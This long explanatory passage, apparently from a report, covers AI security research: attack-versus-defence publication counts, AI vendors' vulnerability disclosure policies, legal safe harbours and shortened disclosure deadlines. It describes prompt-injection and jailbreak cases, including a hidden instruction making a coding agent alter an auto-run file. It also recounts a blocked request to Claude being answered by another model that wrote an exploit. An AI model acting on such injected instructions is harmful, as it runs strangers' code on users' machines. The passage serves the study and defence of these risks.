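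| Papers cited | Attack | Defence | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Published at security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| Published at AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

AI venues published nearly equal numbers of attacks and defences overall, but the ratio varied widely between conferences. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, each had slightly more defences than attacks in the sample. The computer-vision conference CVPR had more than four attacks for every defence. Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. The average was 2.15 attacks per defence.

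Zhang's main explanation is that one success against one model is enough for an attack paper, which only has to show that something can go wrong. A defence paper has to show that nothing will go wrong, at least within stated limits, so a single failure can refute it. If a defence faces 20 kinds of attack and has an independent 95 per cent chance of withstanding each, its chance of withstanding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The defence must also leave the model useful and affordable to run, and it may weaken some other protection, such as privacy.

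Attack researchers can also choose the conditions they test under. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that a model's users send back during training. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single example, which is much easier for the attacker than realistic training. A defence that worked only under the most favourable conditions would not be convincing.

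Cost makes the difference larger. An academic can steal a model by measuring the physical signals a chip gives off, using fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing the theft may require a new chip. A company that develops such a defence may keep it secret, so defences are probably more common in practice than in academic journals.

These explanations are plausible, but citation counts are weak evidence of how the field rewards people. The totals depend heavily on which subjects the 16 papers cover. One paper on attacks against models whose workings are hidden cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while another on defences with mathematical guarantees cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. With duplicates included, the 16 papers cite 1.4 attacks per defence. That ratio falls to 1.1 without the first paper and rises to 1.9 without the second. Zhang accepts that the sample reflects how these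 papers present the field and doesn't directly measure what the field produces.

The average ratio of 2.15 also makes the imbalance look larger than it is. If one survey cites four attacks per defence and another cites four defences per attack, the two are balanced, yet their attack-to-defence ratios average (4 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 2.1. Adding up all the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.7.

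Even an exact count of published papers wouldn't show that reviewers prefer attacks. If researchers submit two attack papers for every defence paper, a conference that accepts a fifth of each will publish twice as many attack papers as defence papers. Acceptance rates would be better evidence, but Zhang doesn't have them. The difference between security and AI venues suggests that a venue's culture matters, although researchers may be sending attacks to the security conferences and defences elsewhere.

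Zhang considers whether the present balance is right because researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. This may be true of new kinds of system, but researchers have been cataloguing adversarial examples for years and would probably learn less from another such attack than from a good defence. Zhang adds that attacks should have become less dominant as the field matured, but the gap in the sample widened between 2017 and 2022. Zhang attributes its later narrowing to the time new papers take to appear in surveys.

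The other counter-view is that the world has enough ideas for defences but too few people turning them into working products. Zhang partly agrees and would extend the support to engineering, maintenance and more realistic testing. This concession matters because paying for more defence papers could easily produce more defences like the ones that failed as soon as outsiders attacked them. Zhang does not say how to change the incentives. One sensible first step would be to give credit for testing a defence thoroughly, including when the defence fails.

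### When the system itself does harm

Another problem is that Zhang's labels count tools that help people avoid face recognition as attacks, because the tools work by defeating a recognition system. Glaze would count as an attack on image models by the same rule, even though people use both kinds of tool to try to protect themselves.

Albert, Penney and colleagues argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that making an AI system more secure can harm the people it is used on. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops robbers from evading it also stops protesters. Other attacks have good uses too. A person might use one to find out whether a company trained its system on their photograph, and then sue the company. Someone refused a loan might use another to check whether the lender's model considers race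 or gender.

Most researchers in the field seem to assume instead that resistance to attack is good in itself, whatever the system is for. For *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read the social impact statements in 88 papers about attacks and defences from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, and judged that 62 made this assumption. They also found that 38 portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, and that only eight rejected that view. Researchers often write such statements in a hurry to satisfy a conference rule, so the statements may not reflect what they believe, but they suggest that few thought the assumption worth questioning.

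Coordinated disclosure rests on the same assumption, because it first warns whoever can fix the system. If a researcher finds that a clothing pattern defeats a government's cameras, reporting it privately to the manufacturer helps the government identify protesters. Publishing the pattern tells the protesters, but the government will see it too. Albert, Penney and colleagues describe how such a contest could escalate until the state identifies people by the way they walk instead of by their faces.

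Nobody can limit the pattern to protesters, so a wanted criminal could wear it too. Albert, Penney and colleagues therefore put most of the responsibility on the companies that sell these systems. They want vendors to refuse customers with poor human rights records, and not to help governments defend the systems against attacks by people those governments are repressing. They admit that such voluntary rules have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry.

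## Whether developers accept reports and protect those who make them

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher keeps a flaw secret for weeks or months. In return, the researcher expects the developer to read the report, try to fix the flaw and not punish anyone for finding it. If developers don't do this, researchers have less reason to wait, and some will publish at once or stop testing.

Developers have not always kept this bargain. Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before anyone published the technique for stealing part of a model, but some makers of coding agents had ignored Rehberger for months before the Month of AI Bugs. These cases can't show how developers usually behave, partly because researchers have more reason to write about companies that ignored them. Companies' written policies allow a broader comparison, but only of what the companies promise.

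### A study of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made that comparison in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Because many companies advertise AI but use very little of it, the team started with lists of AI products in nine categories from the market research company Gartner. Merging products from the same company left 264 vendors. The team looked for any way an outsider could report a vulnerability to each vendor, checking for a standard contact file that some websites carry, going through the main bug bounty platforms and searching the web.

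It found no channel for 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. Companies that provide models did best, with only 8 per cent lacking one. Vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, at 68 per cent, although outsiders may find such platforms harder to attack than a chatbot that anyone can open. Of all vendors, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty and 16 per cent accepted reports under a published policy without paying for them. Another 21 vendors gave little more than an email address.

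That left 168 documents. The team divided them by their headings into elements such as scope, rewards and legal promises, then searched for passages about AI. Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent of the whole sample, mentioned AI flaws. The team split these vendors' text into 422 units and labelled each by subject. To check that the labels didn't depend on one person's judgement, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they would have agreed on 40 per cent of the units by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.816 means they agreed on about 89 per cent.

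Piao and colleagues then sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 "proactive" because they tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, openly encourage such reports, and most of the nine describe or give examples of what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, only list the AI products or types of flaw that their ordinary policy covers. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.

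The largest profile, with 115 vendors, is "silent". These companies accept vulnerability reports but their own policies don't mention AI, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection in one of their products has to guess whether it counts. Forty-nine of them use a platform such as HackerOne, whose form lets the researcher select a type of AI flaw, but the researcher still can't tell whether the vendor will accept the report.

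The remaining 103 vendors are classed as "restrictive", which makes most of them sound more hostile than they are. Only seven refuse AI reports outright, while the other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. One of the seven, the travel site Tripadvisor, was the first vendor in the sample to mention AI in its policy, when it excluded AI in 2018. Many of the 96 may be young companies that haven't set up a channel yet, and publishing an email address would be an easy first step.

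Vendors whose policies mention AI tend to promise researchers more. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18 per cent of the others. Commitments on how quickly the vendor will respond appeared in 65 and 31 per cent respectively. By these percentages, about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offered a safe harbour.

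The size of rewards was less of a problem where programs offered them. Of 33 bug bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

A written policy is an imperfect guide to what a company does. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. It later left Mindgard waiting seven months over a different flaw. Piao and colleagues couldn't see the rules of private bounties or the results of internal testing, so some vendors may do more than they advertise, though others may do less. According to the study, Boucher and colleagues got little response when they told companies that an invisible change to text could disrupt their language software, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

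### What counts as a vulnerability

A company can have a channel for reports, answer promptly and still reject a report because it doesn't regard the flaw as a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors' policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw. In the table, model extraction means stealing all or part of a model, and a hallucination is a false statement a model makes up.

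| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares cover only policies that named the flaw. The 71 per cent for prompt injection comes from 14 mentions, and at most ten of the 264 vendors, or under 4 per cent, had said in writing that they accept such reports. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors nearly always accept reports of a flaw described by the security rule it breaks, such as one customer reading another's files. They are also keen to hear about theft of their own models. They are much less willing to accept reports of flaws in which the model writes something it shouldn't.

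The vendors' most common reason, which eight gave, was that such flaws have too little demonstrable effect on security. Seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Others said that they couldn't reproduce the behaviour reliably, that the risk was low or that they couldn't patch the flaw.

Google made the argument most broadly when it wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". A chatbot that can write a persuasive appeal for a charity can also write one for a fraudster, and no patch will remove only the second ability. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's security are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

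The opposing view is that an attack's outcome matters more than its mechanism. Piao and colleagues trace this view to older work on security. Suppose a travel company's assistant reveals one customer's passport number to another. The first customer suffers the same harm whether the attacker typed a database command into a form or hid a sentence in a hotel review. The company would accept a report of the database attack, so it has no good reason to reject a report of the hidden sentence just because a language model was involved.

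This is convincing for prompt injection. Even if a vendor can't remove the general weakness, it needs to accept reports of leaks to limit the damage they cause.

Judging reports by outcome would mean accepting some jailbreaks and rejecting others. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing an insult exposes nobody's data and could have written the insult without help. But if the user gets competent instructions for a chemical weapon, the possible victims are people outside the session, which Google's argument doesn't account for. A vendor that judged by outcome would reject the first jailbreak and accept the second, but most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them all.

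Some companies have started to make such distinctions. Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, when OpenAI still sent reports of AI flaws to an unpaid channel. Its Safety Bug Bounty now pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, and its private campaigns pay for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards.

Companies can also settle a dispute in advance by making the risk the user's responsibility. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that lets it change any file in its working folder without asking for approval each time. In bounty terms dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that other software on the computer might then run those files, but said this "is not considered to be a vulnerability in Claude Code". If a hidden instruction in a project's documentation made the agent alter a file that the computer runs automatically, a stranger would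 be running code on the programmer's machine. On a strict reading of the terms, Anthropic could still reject a report of this attack.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument, because the user chose to switch off a protection. In the same terms, it still welcomed reports of ways to bypass the approval step when the user has left it on, but warned that it would probably close many as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. Cursor made a similar argument to Mindgard in July 2026 about malicious project folders. Its argument was weaker because the protective setting was off by default, and customers who hadn't been told about the risk could hardly be said to have accepted it.

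The mismatch between vendors' policies and public complaints is greatest for harmful content. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The 41 per cent is probably too high, because journalists are more likely to notice a racist chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak. Piao and colleagues want vendors to track these problems and share data with outside researchers, though they don't ask vendors to start paying for reports. Their proposal seems sensible, since a developer can learn little from a single wrong answer but may find a pattern in a thousand similar ones.

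### Sending one report to several developers

Willing companies still need reports they can use. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the security bodies CERT/CC and CISA, and several public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers, who tried out early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had found. The team identified five problems:

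- Many researchers didn't know that the channels existed, or couldn't tell whether they could stay anonymous and later publish. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- Each system covered different flaws and classified them differently. Google, for instance, defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three under its main programme.
- The forms varied enormously in length, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Long forms discourage researchers, while short ones often leave out details that engineers need.
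- Recipients seldom passed reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.
- Few systems gave any guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. A researcher who attached an image to prove that a model could generate such material might commit a crime by reporting it.

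FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and ends. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but researchers can fill in up to 30.

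Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini. The researcher selects the two models, and the software links to the policies the flaw may violate and suggests where to send the report. The suggestions would include Anthropic and Google, and perhaps a coordinator such as CERT/CC and an incident database. The software then produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The researcher chooses among the suggested recipients and sends the report to all of those chosen at once, through a mix of direct connections to their systems and official email.

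The researcher can also download the report without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it avoids building a collection of working attacks like the one that would make a coordination centre attractive to spies. But every recipient gets a copy, and a leak from any of them would expose all the affected models.

FLARE-AI removes much of the paperwork, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. FLARE-AI also can't make a company act on a report. A developer that considers jailbreaks out of scope can still reject a well-organised report about one. Companies may also receive more weak reports if reporting becomes easier. Anthropic already requires a working demonstration for its bounty and reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

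### The legal risk of testing

A researcher measuring how often a jailbreak works may write a script that sends the same request a thousand times, which can look like abuse to the company. Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", and that interpreting such terms broadly can deter legitimate research.

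A company can stop the work without suing by closing the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. It noted that Congress had encouraged companies to offer bounties and protection to security researchers, but not yet to people studying AI safety, and proposed extending the protection to them. A ban can also increase a researcher's legal risk. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that banned researchers sometimes open new accounts or hide their location behind a proxy server to continue their work.

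In the United States, part of that danger came from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. An existing exemption covered good-faith security research, but a researcher who tests whether a chatbot is biased against women may not be doing security research in the legal sense.

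Jonathan Weiss therefore petitioned for a new exemption. The exemption would have let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Academic researchers and HackerOne supported the request, and the Justice Department called for specific legal protection for AI research. NTIA, a government agency the Copyright Office must consult, also supported enabling such research.

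The Librarian of Congress rejected the petition in October 2024 on the recommendation of Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she considered the trustworthiness of AI important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. She also reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

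That reasoning gave researchers part of what they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, several common techniques don't violate Section 1201 on their own. These include prompt injection, jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and exceeding limits on how fast a user can send requests. The article's writers campaigned for the exemption and might want to present a defeat as a partial victory, but their account fits Perlmutter's argument, since an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't help these researchers much if that law isn't what stops them.

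The protection is still narrow. A company can ban the new account as well, or argue that the researcher broke its terms of service or violated the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department said in 2022 it would stop seeking criminal charges under that law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't restrain companies, and it also doesn't cover research that isn't about security.

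The next round of copyright exemptions has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the existing exemption for good-faith security research. In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review. It also grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until February to respond, and supporters have until 22 March to reply. Exemptions from this round would take effect in October 2027, three years after the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for AI research.

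British researchers are also waiting for legal protection. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly newsletter from disclose.io, reported in early September that a House of Lords committee hadn't yet reached an amendment on the Computer Misuse Act. The amendment would require the government to report within a year on whether good-faith researchers need a legal defence, but wouldn't itself create one.

Publishing research carries its own legal risk. In July 2026 a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on exploiting iPhones because it involved trade secrets, according to *Policy Pulse*. AI companies could make similar claims about research that reveals how a model works. Google describes its models' architecture and weights as sensitive intellectual property, and OpenAI has persuaded Carlini's team to withhold one such detail.

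### What a safe harbour covers

Because the law is uncertain, researchers depend heavily on companies' own promises. On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and give the researchers legal protection. HackerOne already had a safe harbour for security research, and the new one extends the idea to AI safety and other unintended behaviour, which the older wording might not cover.

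According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), the safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This limit is hard to avoid, since a company can't waive someone else's rights, but it leaves a large gap in protection for researchers who test AI products. Suppose a bank adopts the safe harbour for a customer-service assistant that runs on another company's model. The bank has agreed not to sue a researcher who tests the assistant, but the model's developer hasn't agreed to anything and might still ban the researcher for sending the model jailbreaks through the bank's website.

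Somebody also has to decide what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which explains the older protections for security research, gives research done for extortion as a clear example of bad faith. It advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and tells both sides to settle disagreements by looking to common practice in security research. That works for websites, where researchers have decades of practice to consult, but it is less helpful for deciding how much dangerous chemistry a chatbot may produce before a test has gone too far.

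Governments have suggested wording that allows for some honest mistakes by researchers. According to *Policy Pulse*, the disclosure guide that CISA and its foreign partners issued in July 2026 includes a model safe harbour for researchers who make a "good-faith effort to comply" with the company's rules. Anthropic's terms also protect a good-faith effort, but only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made one.

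This difference matters most when the researcher and the company are already in dispute. A researcher who stumbles on another customer's data, stops and reports it has followed Anthropic's rules, which explicitly cover accidental access. But if Anthropic thinks the researcher looked at more than was necessary, it decides whether its own promise still applies. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith, which should reassure most people, though a researcher who is about to embarrass the company may want a firmer promise.

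### Who decides when to publish

Anthropic's terms contain a similar tension over publication. The company says it will "fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability, or even its existence, to the public or any third party until they have "written confirmation" from Anthropic, which makes the right closer to permission.

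Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, evaluate it promptly and make its best efforts to keep the researcher informed. Its terms refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but set no deadline of their own for Anthropic to fix the flaw or allow publication. CERT/CC's 45-day limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on the vendor's consent.

In the February 2025 policy on its own website, Anthropic made silence about the vulnerability one of the conditions for presuming that a researcher was acting in good faith. The 2026 bounty terms put this requirement in a separate section on disclosure, but the safe harbour, Anthropic's promise not to sue, still covers only research that follows the policy. A researcher who waited 90 days, heard nothing useful and then published could therefore lose that protection.

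It isn't clear whether a researcher may announce a deadline. Anthropic protects researchers only if their reports are "unconditional" and free of threats. The rule sensibly excludes people who demand money to keep quiet, but it could also cover notices like Project Zero's, which state what will happen if a vendor misses a date. A nervous lawyer might therefore advise an independent researcher not to send one.

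None of this shows that Anthropic has used its terms to bury a flaw. The company is also more generous than some in promising never to stop a researcher from reporting a similar vulnerability to other vendors, which helps with transferable flaws. But researchers have to trust Anthropic to confirm within a reasonable time, and a deadline is meant to make that trust unnecessary. Anthropic could keep nearly all the benefits of coordination by allowing publication after its written confirmation or after 90 days, whichever came first, with an extension for unusually dangerous flaws.

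Schneier (2025) repeated his 2007 warning that giving vendors advance notice was a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". He posted it next to the summary of a talk that called on companies and bug bounty platforms to ban non-disclosure agreements. His argument applies especially to paid programmes, because a researcher who needs the bounty, or the legal protection that comes with it, can't credibly threaten to publish. The company then loses one of its main reasons to fix the flaw quickly.

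### Reports to governments

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. According to *Policy Pulse*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day deadline. A researcher's private report doesn't trigger this duty if nobody has exploited the flaw. The EU's AI Act separately provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but those reports concern harm that has already happened.

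China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, go further. A vendor must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. Finders generally may not publish before the vendor has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules, a researcher in China who found one affecting both a Chinese and an American model could tell the two developers, but could not send the details to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

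## How long a flaw stays secret, and whether repair keeps up

A 90-day disclosure window depends on the assumption that attackers probably won't find the flaw themselves while the developer is repairing it. It also depends on the assumption that, after the patch comes out, they will need some time to work out what it changed and write an exploit, which gives users a chance to install the patch.

AI weakens both assumptions. If a researcher found a flaw by asking a model to search some code, a criminal can ask a similar model to do the same. Models can also explain what a patch repairs, which reveals where the weakness is in copies that nobody has updated.

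Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their windows for these reasons in November 2026, three days apart. The change should protect users if rediscovery (someone else independently finding the same flaw) is now common and developers can repair flaws faster than before. The evidence on both points is weaker than the new policies suggest.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Estimates from before the current AI tools differed widely. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private stock of about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android, and found that 15 to 20 per cent had a second discoverer within a year. For Android alone, 20 per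 cent did within 90 days. Both estimates could be right for the flaws they covered, because the owners of a private stock probably prefer flaws they expect to last, whereas thousands of people look for flaws in popular browsers and phones to earn bounties. On either estimate, most flaws would stay secret for 90 days.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no number. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Lang (2026) wrote that Red Hat was seeing several groups using AI report the same flaw before the agreed publication date. Red Hat distributes open-source software to businesses, so it hears about many flaws early. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*,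 Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found several flaws that maintainers appeared to have patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also mentions a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

All these duplicates came from people who report what they find. Attackers don't, so a count of duplicate reports would leave out the rediscoveries that do the most damage. It would also include many harmless ones, where the second finder was another defender.

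To illustrate what a shorter window could gain, suppose a flaw has a 50 per cent chance of rediscovery within 90 days, and the daily chance is constant. The flaw then has a 2^(−t/90) chance of staying secret for t days. The table compares this invented rate with the 2017 figure for Android.

| Disclosure window | Chance of rediscovery, illustrative rate | Chance of rediscovery, 2017 Android rate |
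|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 50% | 20% |
| 60 days | 37% | 14% |
| 45 days | 29% | 11% |
| 30 days | 21% | 7% |

At the illustrative rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 more than halves the risk of rediscovery, but someone else still finds one flaw in five within the window. The real gain may be smaller, because the daily chance of rediscovery probably isn't constant. When a better model comes out, many people run it on the same popular software in the same few weeks. Rediscoveries would then bunch near the start of the window, too early for a shorter deadline to prevent them.

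### How quickly attackers use a patch

Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch and its exploitation as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, cites a flaw in the programming tool marimo that somebody tried to exploit nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the gap was 20 hours.

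Madhavapeddy helps to maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw in it that somebody had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. When he tried to use Claude to look for other problems in the code, its cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems after he told it roughly what kind of flaw to look for. His agent then wrote a working exploit against his own test server in under a minute.

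He posted the proposed fix publicly so that other developers could check it. Ordinarily, a release within a week or two would have been reasonable. About ten minutes after posting, he noticed requests on his website that matched the flaw, and he concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code for fixes. He released the repaired version on 22 August.

The ten-minute interval is weaker evidence than it looks. Scanners send similar requests to websites all the time, so one site's logs aren't enough to establish that the posted fix prompted these. The fix was also public by then, so the case is mainly a warning against discussing a repair in the open before releasing it. Madhavapeddy's experiment with DeepSeek is more worrying for people who keep flaws secret, since the model needed only a hint. But he already knew there was something to find, and an attacker without the hint would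 have had to search much more code.

AI agents used to depend heavily on public descriptions of vulnerabilities to exploit them. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 vulnerabilities (87 per cent) when it had their descriptions and only one (7 per cent) when it didn't. Newer models find many more flaws without a description, but having one presumably still saves them a lot of work.

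He also cites a widely repeated figure, the average time from patch to exploitation, which was about 63 days in 2018–19, fell below zero in 2024 and is now minus seven days. A negative average means that exploitation comes before the patch on average, but attackers may still exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is (9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10, or minus seven days, even though users had three days to install nine of the ten patches. The average also excludes flaws that nobody exploited. It is good evidence that attackers have become faster, but it says little about how long a particular flaw will stay secret.

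### The deadlines of November 2026

On 13 November, Project Zero announced that it would publish each vulnerability a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had a fix. The limit is now 90 days. It falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days that its previous rule gave users to install a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can learn the details from the patch almost immediately, so holding them back creates "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero has also ended the 14-day grace period for vendors running slightly late, and publication no longer depends on whether a bug counts as fixed. It now finds too many bugs to negotiate over each one, and software can apply a rule that depends only on the date.

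The new rule is more lenient for a vendor that works quickly. Under the old rule, a bug that the vendor fixed on day 20 became public on day 50, but now it becomes public on day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. A vendor that takes 85 days to fix a bug is worse off, because its users now get five days to install the patch instead of 30.

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs, and they raised three objections. Cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers unfixed vulnerabilities while vendors were still improving their procedures. Vendors might also rush to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones that other people had reported. And a vendor that knew it couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts, which deals fairly well with the first and third objections. It does less to stop vendors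 from putting Project Zero's bugs first, since a bug with a publication date will still attract more attention than a worse bug without one.

There are a few exceptions. Flaws under active attack come under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may publish early if the details are already public, and it occasionally gives more time for hardware, as it did for flaws in processors.

Anthropic announced its own change on 16 November. It will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 for everything. The new limits apply only to reports it sends on or after 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. After a patch comes out, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

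Anthropic has kept much more room for exceptions than Project Zero. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress to ask for another 14 days, so a critical flaw could stay secret for 44 days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven more. Anthropic will also negotiate a timetable for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose repair requires changing a technical standard. The new limits don't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

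The two policies disagree most clearly about severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines because, as Silvanovich rightly argues, severity affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. But the expected harm from waiting depends on both. A severe flaw makes both a long wait and publication without a patch more dangerous, so severity alone doesn't determine whether the deadline should be shorter or longer. It is more useful for deciding which of 20 reports a maintainer should fix first. Anthropic's shorter limit for serious flaws serves that purpose, although Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer's severity rating, and a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gets 15 more days. In practice the policies differ less, because Project Zero only reports flaws of substantial severity.

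OpenAI has set no disclosure deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, makes private reports the default and usually requires the developer's consent to publication. OpenAI may publish without consent if, for instance, attackers are exploiting the flaw, or the developer can't be reached or hasn't shown "appropriate diligence".

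| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | No fixed limit |
| Severity changes the limit | No | Yes | No fixed limit to change |
| Extra time | Rare, mainly for hardware | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Open-ended |
| Full details after a patch | On the original date | Usually 30 days later | Usually when the developer agrees |

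OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the reason that the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. Anthropic and Project Zero shared this expectation about AI but reached the opposite conclusion, mostly because they were thinking about attackers while OpenAI was thinking about maintainers. OpenAI's approach resembles Microsoft's from 2010 and also puts little pressure on a slow developer.

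### The PHP flaws

The best test of these policies so far is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70 per cent of websites, by some estimates. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an outsider run code on a web server.

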